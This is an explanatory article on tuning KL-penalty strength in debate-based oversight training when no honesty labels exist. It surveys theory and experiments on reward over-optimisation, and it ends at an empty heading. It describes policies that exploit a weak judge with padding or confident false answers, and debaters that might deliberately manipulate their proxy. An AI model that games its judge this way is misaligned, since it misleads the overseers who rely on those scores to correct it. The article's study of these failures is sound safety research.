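# How strong to make the KL penalty in oversight training when honesty cannot be measured

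## What the penalty does and why it is hard to tune

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. It is usually used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes highly rated answers more likely. Scoring systems make mistakes, and a model trained long enough against one tends to find answers that are rated too highly. The penalty limits how far the model can shift toward those answers, and a single number, β, sets its strength. Choosing β is routine when someone can check the model's answers, but often nobody can in oversight training, where a strong model learns from the verdicts of a weaker judge.

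### Why weak judges train strong models

Some tasks can be checked automatically. A program can run code against tests, or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, and training can use the result directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks that have no such check: summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's logs, open-ended research, and questions that turn on value judgements. People can grade some of this work. But human labels are expensive, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and developers typically collect them offline, so the labels may describe answers the model no longer gives.

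More money does not solve the harder case, where a system works at or above human level. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may then be unable to judge the system's output efficiently, even with the system's own justification. This creates the problem researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback during training when the judge has limited skill and time.

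Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it natural for developers to use the previous generation of model to judge the next. The judge can be much weaker than the model it judges. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues studied, on the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the strong model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge (Gemini 3 Flash) solved 12.5%. The judge therefore has to assess solutions to puzzles it mostly can't solve, which can work because checking a solution is sometimes easier than finding one. Model judges also have known biases, such as favoring longer answers, and a policy (the model in training) can learn to exploit them.

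### How a debate produces a reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by having a second strong model argue against the first. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and each debater is trained to maximise its chance of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of objection to a point it can settle, without surveying every destination. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

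Recent experiments mostly use a lopsided version. A proposer answers the question, a critic attacks the answer, and the judge rules on whether the answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's verdict eight times per debate and used the share of votes for the proposer, r, as the proposer's reward, with 1 − r going to the critic. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This reward is the judge score. (Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so in their version both can win.)

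The judge score is always available, but it cannot establish for certain whether an answer is true. An honesty label would be a trusted record of whether the answer is true and not misleading. Experiments generally use a narrower measure. In its post on the safety case sketch, UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute, where Buhl and colleagues work) defines honesty as outputting correct answers. Kenton and colleagues check only the final answer, which a model can reach by flawed reasoning.

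In theory, a good enough debate might make the penalty unnecessary. Buhl and colleagues want a game in which, once both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer earns more than an honest one. This requires debaters that do not hold back rewarding strategies during training, a protocol that defeats false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find, and human judgements that reliably reward correct answers. They say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first. Where these conditions fail, the policy can exploit the judge, raising its score without giving more correct or honest answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge. A KL penalty guards against it, but a strong penalty also keeps the debaters short of the game's equilibrium, which training must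 reach for Buhl and colleagues' argument to hold.

### Measuring the departure

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to some question, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference model, the frozen model that the policy started from. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

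The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, a question might have two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A a probability of 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats.

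The penalty is much larger for making a rare answer common. If the reference model gave A with probability 0.01 and the policy raises that to 0.5, the divergence is 1.61 nats. This makes the penalty useful against judge exploitation, provided the reference model seldom writes the exploits. But the formula contains only probabilities, so the penalty for adopting a misleading answer is the same as for adopting a true one that is equally rare under the reference model.

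### The objective and its exact solution

The training objective combines the two quantities. For each question, training looks for the policy that maximises

expected judge score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The objective comes from control theory, in work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It has an exact solution, which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies with the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics:

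π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The policy π* gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one. π* maximizes the objective because the objective can be rewritten as β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

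Return to the two answers with reference probability 0.5 each, and let the judge score A at 1 and B at 0. With β = 0.5, A's weight is 0.5 · exp(2) = 3.69 and B's is 0.5 · exp(0) = 0.5. A's share of the total is 0.88. Other values of β give:

| β | Multiplier on A, exp(1/β) | Probability of A | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
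| 0.2 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.65 |

β is an exchange rate between judge score and departure from the reference model. At the optimum, the last small step away from the reference model buys judge score at a rate of exactly β per nat, and any further step would buy less than it costs. The same rate shows up in the odds between two answers: each advantage of β in judge score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. One consequence is that β means nothing without the scale of the score. If a developer moves the judge from a 0–1 scale to a 0–10 scale, β has to grow tenfold to leave the solution unchanged.

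As β grows, the policy returns to the reference model. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that as β shrinks, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model can produce at all. That condition rules out very few answers, because a language model gives almost every string of words some positive probability, however tiny. The penalty therefore discourages strange answers but does not forbid them.

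The score advantage needed to overcome the penalty can be surprisingly small. Suppose the reference model produces, once in a million attempts, a style of answer that fools the judge. That style needs a score advantage of β · log(1,000,000), or 13.8β, to become as likely as ordinary answers. With β = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, an advantage of 0.69 is enough.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is a prior belief about what a good answer looks like, the judge score is evidence, and π* is the updated belief. β determines how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while an extremely weak one amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth. A developer who picks β is therefore making a claim, implicitly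 or explicitly, about how reliable the judge is.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the solution has the same form whether the scores come from human preferences or from an answer checker, so the mathematics gives no way to tell a judge's errors from its insights. The paper also notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of this objective, so a real training run may stop well short of π* or move towards a different policy.

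### Four ways to limit the same departure

Instead of setting a penalty coefficient, a developer can keep a policy near its reference model by setting a KL budget K and maximising the judge score subject to KL ≤ K. The best policies under a budget come from the same family as π*. In the two-answer example, a budget of 0.33 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. But when the questions or the judge change, a fixed coefficient keeps the trade-off between judge score and KL constant while the distance from the reference varies, whereas a fixed budget holds the distance constant and lets the trade-off vary.

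Early stopping limits divergence without an extra term. Training starts at the reference model, where the divergence is zero, and tends to move away as updates accumulate, so capping the number of steps roughly limits the divergence. A developer can also halt the run at a chosen divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold. In the evidence it cites, the penalty produced more proxy reward (the counterpart of the judge score) at the same divergence but no more true reward. The two methods are close substitutes, though they still produce different policies.

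Best-of-n involves no training. The reference model writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the best. A larger n means more optimisation against the judge, and a standard formula puts the divergence from the reference model at

log n − (n − 1)/n.

That comes to 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 2.05 nats for n = 20. Each further doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats, so even heavy sampling corresponds to a fairly small departure.

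Many papers state the formula as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, two answers are equally likely and score 1 and 0. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 10, the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40.

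For long free-text answers, the bound is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. With n = 20 and δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.001 nats. Their proof assumes that no two answers tie. A judge that gives only a few distinct scores will produce many ties, and the divergence then levels off once nearly every batch contains a top-scored answer.

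*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) relates the KL budget to best-of-n by comparing the best policy under a budget K with best-of-n at n = exp(K). For a budget of 3 nats, n is about 20, and the actual divergence is at most 2.05 nats, which is within the budget. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n as a low-compute stand-in for training to see how a given amount of optimisation affects a judge.

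### Two errors, and the missing measurement

If the penalty is too strong, the policy barely moves from the reference model, and the developer gets little from the training run. If it is too weak, the policy learns to exploit the judge. Zhao's examples of this in language models include padding that raises the score and confident but false answers. According to Elasky and colleagues, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds reward.

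Calling a strong penalty the safe choice assumes that the reference model is honest. The penalty pulls the policy towards whatever the reference model does, so if that model misleads people on one question in ten, an infinitely strong penalty preserves exactly that rate. If the reference model is honest, the problem is to find how far the policy can move from it before the judge's errors outweigh its useful feedback.

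The usual way to choose a value like β in machine learning is to train several copies of the model with different values, say 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and test each copy on the same held-out validation questions. The developer then uses the β whose copy gave answers that best match trusted labels. This doesn't require a theory of how judges fail. If true quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, the comparison shows where it peaks.

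Without honesty labels, the developer can still train the copies, collect their answers, and record the judge score and KL divergence for each, but cannot tell which copy is the most honest. The judge score can't replace the labels because, under the exact solution, it can only rise or stay level as β falls. In the table it rises from 0.55 to 0.993 (with scores of 1 and 0, the expected score equals the probability of A), and it would rise in the same way whether A were the true answer or a convincing falsehood. Selecting by judge score therefore always leads to the weakest penalty tested. The KL divergence measures how far each copy has moved, but not whether the move was an improvement.

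Switching to another of the four limits does not help, since K, n and the stopping step all need the same comparison. For the stopping step, Kenton and colleagues point out that without ground-truth labels, practitioners cannot tell when exploitation begins or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) is best. They could measure both in their own experiment because they chose mathematics problems with known answers and kept those answers out of debate training. They also observe that anyone with such labels for the real task would simply train on them. So for most tasks that need a weak judge, nobody can tune the penalty in the ordinary way.

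Choosing the penalty using expensive expert labels should take far less data than training a model, since it means setting only one number, but a small batch is still unlikely to be enough. If two settings yield 75% and 73% correct answers, a developer needs roughly 3,800 labelled answers from each before the gap is twice its standard error, assuming independent samples. Putting the same questions to both copies of the model reduces that number. The labels also have to be correct, which is hard to ensure because the questions are chosen for being difficult for experts to judge.

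## What theory says about the best strength

Someone who knew exactly how a judge errs could calculate the best β by hand from the exact solution in the previous section. A small invented example shows how narrow the range of good β values can be and which facts about the judge determine it.

### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a reference model answers a question in one of three ways. With probability 0.989 it gives an ordinary answer, honest but mediocre, which the judge scores at 0.5. With probability 0.01 it gives a superior answer, also honest, which the judge scores at 0.8. With probability 0.001 it gives an exploit, a false answer that the judge mistakenly scores at 0.9.

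Under the exact solution, each kind of answer is weighted by its reference probability times exp(score/β). The superior answer becomes more likely than the ordinary one when exp(0.3/β) exceeds 0.989/0.01 = 98.9, which happens when β is below 0.3/log(98.9) = 0.065. The exploit becomes more likely than the superior answer when exp(0.1/β) exceeds 0.01/0.001 = 10, which happens when β is below 0.1/log(10) = 0.043. The superior answer is therefore the most likely of the three when β is between 0.043 and 0.065.

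| β | Ordinary | Superior | Exploit | Mean judge score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 79.5% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 12.4% | 50.4% | 37.2% | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% | 0.89 | 6.5 |

The mean judge score rises throughout, as it must under the exact solution. The good range is easy to miss, and all four trial values in the previous section (0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3) fall outside it.

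With the other numbers unchanged, the range disappears if the exploit scores above 0.95. If it scored 1.0, for example, lowering β past 0.2/log(10) = 0.087 would make the exploit more likely than the superior answer before the superior answer became more likely than the ordinary one. No value of β would then make the superior answer the most likely, and its probability would never exceed 24%.

The average answer can be poor even when the most likely answer is good. Suppose an ordinary answer is truly worth 0.5 and a superior one 0.8. If an exploit is also worth 0.5, average true value peaks at β = 0.05. If an exploit is worth nothing, the peak moves to about β = 0.076, and the average at β = 0.05 is 0.47, below the reference model's 0.50. The best strength therefore also depends on how bad the exploits are.

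The judge's scores can't reveal any of this, because they make the exploit look like an even better version of the superior answer.

### A budget set by the amount of data

A rule based on something developers can count would avoid this problem. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one for reward models, which learn to score answers from comparisons that record which of two answers is better. The rule sets the KL budget, K, from the number of comparisons, M.

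They assume a large universe of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given question makes each answer relevant with probability p. The policy sees the M comparisons and then picks a relevant answer, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about rewards. Its average gain over the reference policy then satisfies

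gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain. The first uses only the KL budget, K. Whatever information the policy has, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best t gives a bound of σ√(2K). This matches the square-root rise that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023. The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the question, and give no information about any other answer. At best, the policy picks the top answer among those 2pM. The highest of N normal draws averages at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

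Raising the KL budget K above log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues advise setting K near log(pM). Here M is the number of comparisons, and p is a stylised measure of how far comparisons made for one question help with another. With 300,000 comparisons, the advised budget is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 5.7 nats if p = 0.001. The experiments do not estimate p, so a developer has little basis for choosing between these budgets.

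The theory also leaves some uncertainty about the budget. Aouad and colleagues prove a lower bound by constructing a set of comparisons that lets a policy achieve a gain of the same order, but with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). They describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2. Since gain grows with the square root of K, the budget is uncertain by a factor of two, roughly 6.3 or 12.6 nats when p = 1. The lower bound requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. At p = 0.001 it is 0.77, so only the upper bound holds.

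The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores were treated as the truth. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned to score answers from those labels. The researchers then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, ran best-of-n with the small models' scores, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

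For the 0.6-billion model, this peak closely followed a + b√(log M) over ten dataset sizes, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). A straight line in M had an R² of only 0.571. A fit using log M without the square root had an R² of 0.990, too close to tell the two forms apart, although the square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger models when labels were noiseless. The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

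This is good evidence about the peak's height, but a developer needs to know its location. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold reward, which the developer cannot measure. Their largest n, 8,192, corresponds to about 8.0 nats, so their best-of-n test did not go far enough to check a recommendation of 12.6 nats.

Their theory also gives no reason to worry that the budget is too large. In the construction behind the lower bound, the score of each answer is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward, so raising K never lowers the true reward, though the gains level off. The paper warns that a faster-growing budget risks over-optimisation, but that risk has to come from errors that the theory doesn't include.

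Those are the errors that matter in oversight training. The theory assumes that comparison labels reflect the true reward, sometimes with random noise that averages out over many comparisons. A weak judge makes some of the same mistakes every time, and collecting more of its verdicts only records those mistakes more precisely. In the three-answer example, the policy knows the judge's scores exactly, as if from unlimited comparisons, so the rule would set no limit. A budget of 12.6 nats would not restrict the policy, since always giving the exploit uses only log(1,000) = 6.9 nats. A budget of 5.7 nats would still let exploits reach 73% of answers. The log(pM) rule is best understood as a limit on what a finite set of trustworthy comparisons can support, and a weak judge does not provide trustworthy comparisons.

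### Capping how much likelier any answer becomes

Other theoretical results cover cases where the judge is systematically wrong. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

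A quantilizer ranks the reference model's answers by score and samples at random from the top fraction q, in the proportions the reference model would use. At q = 1 it is the reference model, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference model.

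This holds whatever errors the judge makes. The quantilizer also gets the highest score of any policy that satisfies the same cap, because it works down the ranking from the top, giving each answer as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because an answer can only win if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability.

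In the three-answer example, a developer willing to accept exploits in 10% of answers could set q = 0.01. The top 1% contains all the exploits and nine-tenths of the superior answers, so the quantilizer gives 10% exploits and 90% superior answers, at a divergence of 4.5 nats. The KL-penalised policy with the same divergence gives 46% exploits, and its mean judge score is barely higher, at 0.83 against 0.81. The quantilizer gives fewer exploits because it limits how much likelier each answer can become, whereas KL divergence limits only the average log ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, so the policy can still make one rare answer hundreds of times likelier.

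To set q, the developer needs the expected harm of the reference model's own answers. Measuring it takes honesty labels, but far fewer than the usual tuning method needs, because one set of labels, collected on the reference model before training starts, works for every value of q. Still, the developer needs about 3,000 labelled answers with no exploits among them to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is an exploit, and the exploits must not fool the labellers. The developer also needs an estimate of the exploit rate rather than an assumption that the reference model is "honest", because a 10% tolerance allows a ratio of 100 if 0.1% of the model's answers are exploits and 10,000 if 0.001% are.

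### Correlation and angle

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a judge's quality by r, the correlation between its scores and the true values across the reference model's behaviour. For a model that gives one answer to each question, their main theorem becomes

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [judge gain / σ_judge − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the true values and the judge scores under the reference model. χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of departure from the reference model, equal to the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the policy's answers. It uses the ratio itself, while KL uses the ratio's logarithm, so it penalises a large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily.

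Rescaling the right-hand side gives a training objective, which is to maximise judge score minus λ√χ², where the penalty strength is λ = σ_judge · √(1 − r²). The penalty is zero when the judge is perfectly correlated and grows as the correlation weakens.

The formula works well in the three-answer example when exploits are worth nothing. The correlation r is then 0.63 and λ is 0.025. The resulting policy gives 87% superior answers and 13% exploits, with an average true value of 0.70, while no KL penalty gets above 0.54. But this calculation used the true values. If a developer instead estimates r from 500 labelled answers by the reference model, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no exploit. In that case the judge's scores agree with the true values on every sampled answer, so the estimate of r is 1, the formula sets the penalty to zero, and training produces only exploits.

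The formula does not carry over to a KL penalty either. A small χ² divergence implies a small KL divergence, but the reverse is false, so limiting KL does not secure the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues call the choice of KL coefficient "less clear theoretically", and they tried a wider range of values for it. They picked the best coefficient for each method by true reward. In their language-model experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the best χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 for unpenalised training. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the framework, likewise presents the correlation as an assumption.

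In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to decide when training should stop. They represent a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action and a reward as a vector of what each action is worth, so expected reward is the dot product of the two. After a projection that removes irrelevant differences, the judge's reward vector and the true one are separated by an angle θ. If θ = 0, they rank all policies identically. Training first moves the policy in the direction of the judge's vector. No action can have a probability below zero, so when the policy reaches that limit, it has to change direction. If it turns far enough, the true reward starts to fall.

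The stopping rule is based on how much judge score each step gains per unit of distance moved. Training stops when that rate drops below sin θ times the highest possible rate, or half of it when θ is 30 degrees. A step at angle φ to the judge's vector could be at an angle of φ + θ to the true one, so it is certain not to lower the true reward only while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate of gain declines steadily, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point in the run.

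Tests of the rule used small simulated environments such as grid worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Stopping by the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule needs an upper bound on θ. If the developer's bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as not stopping early.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ either from how the judge learned its rewards and how much data it used, or directly from experts' judgement of the true reward. The second option needs the labels that are missing. Estimating θ from the amount of data has the same weakness as the log(pM) rule when errors are systematic.

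The angle also fits language models poorly. For single answers, cos θ is the correlation between judge and truth across all possible answers, each weighted equally no matter how likely the model is to give it. In the three-answer example, the exploit therefore counts as much as the ordinary answer, so the correlation is −0.38 and the angle is 112 degrees. At that angle, even the first step along the judge's vector would be harmful. For a real language model, the angle would mostly reflect how the judge scores gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish.

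### When extreme errors decide the outcome

A correlation can be high even if the judge makes a few enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models such mistakes by treating the judge's score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

If the reference model's judge scores are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², so it scores above one million once in a trillion answers. A policy that does so once in 100,000 answers raises the average score by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the reference model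 is under 0.0002 nats. If the huge scores come from errors, the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. The theory therefore gives no intermediate best setting in this case. In the heavy-tailed case, keeping the divergence small does not rule out catastrophic policies, although Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find these policies even when they exist.

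A developer can check part of this condition without honesty labels by looking at the distribution of the scores. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, they scored 16,000 answers sampled from a chat model and found a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.026.

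This evidence concerns the tail of the score. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, though Kwa and colleagues point out that exceptions are possible. The independence condition is harder to establish because checking it requires true values, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be violated in practice.

The heavy-tailed failure requires scores with no upper limit, so it can't happen in debate training when the rewards are vote shares between 0 and 1. But debate training doesn't fit the reassuring case either, because that case requires an unbounded true value and independent errors. In the three-answer example, all scores are below 1, and the policy still comes to favor exploits as β falls. Bounding the judge's scores therefore rules out one kind of failure but doesn't determine where the peak is.

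### Whether to limit the policy or repair the score

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to relying on a KL limit at all. With either a penalty or a budget, training still maximises the same score, only over a smaller set of policies near the reference model, where the score can still be wrong. They call the limit a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts the damage without correcting the score. It can also exclude good policies that are far from the reference model.

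The three-answer example supports this. At β = 0.1, the policy has moved only 0.44 nats from the reference model, but superior answers have become 16 times as common and exploits 44 times as common. The penalty keeps exploits' total share low for now, but it doesn't make the policy prefer the honest answer.

Wang and colleagues instead change what the policy optimises. They consider every reward within a distance δ of the learned one and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy's regret under a given reward is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. The resulting policy spreads probability over several high-scoring answers instead of putting it all on the top one. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model used as the true reward, their method reached a peak gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a common training algorithm.

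That comparison doesn't settle whether repairing the score beats a well-chosen limit, because the runs used no explicit KL penalty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate after the policy drifts too far, so a developer still has to decide when to stop. The developer must also choose δ, which sets how much to distrust the score. Wang and colleagues first estimated δ by scoring a pilot sample with both the training reward model and the gold one, then tuned the remaining settings against the gold model. That procedure needs a trusted evaluator, and on tasks without one, δ is as hard to choose as β.

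The case for a limit appears in the same paper. Write h for the size of the judge's error on an answer. For any positive number c,

average h under the policy ≤ (1/c) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of exp(c · h) under π₀)].

The last term depends only on the judge and the reference model, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is the only part of the bound that grows as the policy moves. In the three-answer example, with exploits worth nothing, the best choice of c limits the average error to 0.10 at β = 0.1 and to 0.59 at β = 0.05, while the actual errors are 0.04 and 0.34. Calculating these limits requires the rate and size of the judge's errors under the reference model, which are again unknown without labels. Even so, the inequality gives a reason to treat divergence as a warning, as Wang and colleagues do with a δ that grows as the policy drifts.

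The two approaches are compatible because debate is an attempt to repair the score, and a limit can guard against the errors that remain.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a guarantee that requires neither labels nor any knowledge of the judge. A divergence of K nats cannot change the probability of any event by more than √(K/2). If K is 0.02 nats, the share of honest answers can fall by at most 10 percentage points, but the average of a 0–1 judge score can also rise by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the permitted change reaches 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. In the three-answer example, the superior answer is the most likely one only above that point, between about 2.1 and 4.6 nats.

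## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Each rule in the previous section requires some fact about the judge's errors that a developer does not have. An experimenter can supply that fact by letting a large "gold" reward model define the truth, as Aouad and colleagues did. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from the gold model's labels and replaces the judge in training. The experimenter records both models' scores and the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model. Because the gold model can easily score any number of answers, the experimenter can plot true quality against KL divergence, a curve that developers do not have in oversight training.

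### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held out a tenth of the pairs for validation. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised it with best-of-n and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They shifted the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, which makes every gold score a gain over the reference model.

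One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, above the sponge, so it evidently makes mistakes too, but the experiment treats its score as the truth.

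Single questions are erratic like this one, while averages over many questions gave smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a controls the initial rise, and b controls the losses that accumulate with distance. Both are fitted separately for each formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the reference model, where it implies an infinite slope.

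If errors and true rewards were both normally distributed, independent errors could not cause the fall after the peak. This is an instance of the light-tailed case in the previous section. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalize this explanation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With unlimited labels on the reference model's answers, training would produce the reward model that fits those answers best. But if no reward model of that type can match human preferences everywhere, a different one would usually fit the changed policy's answers better, and more labels on the old answers would not fix this. Their method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is now more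 likely to write. This requires no new labels, but it does not correct any existing labels that are wrong.

### What moved the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the value of a stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score.

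The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion one, although the larger policy started from a better position and gained less. If this held for weak judges, a developer could keep the same KL budget as the policy grew larger than its judge. But the experiment covered only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expect that a policy able to do so might not follow these trends at all, and a debater trained to persuade could be such a policy.

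Retraining the proxy on fresh labels during a run should also move the peak. Suppose a developer divides the run into k rounds and retrains the proxy before each one on the latest policy's answers. If a and b stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the formula gains the term b · d · log k, and the peak moves to k times its original distance in d, or k² times in nats. Gao and colleagues derived this term but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

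In one set of runs, the researchers added an explicit KL penalty, with the policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty worked like early stopping and raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. They say this result may be especially sensitive to other training settings.

If the result holds, a developer choosing β is choosing where to stop on a single curve. However, that curve is specific to the training method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the KL at which best-of-n peaks, though easy to find, cannot be used as the KL budget for training. The two methods' curves are much closer when gold score is plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning still reached the higher peak.

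### How exactly the peak must be known

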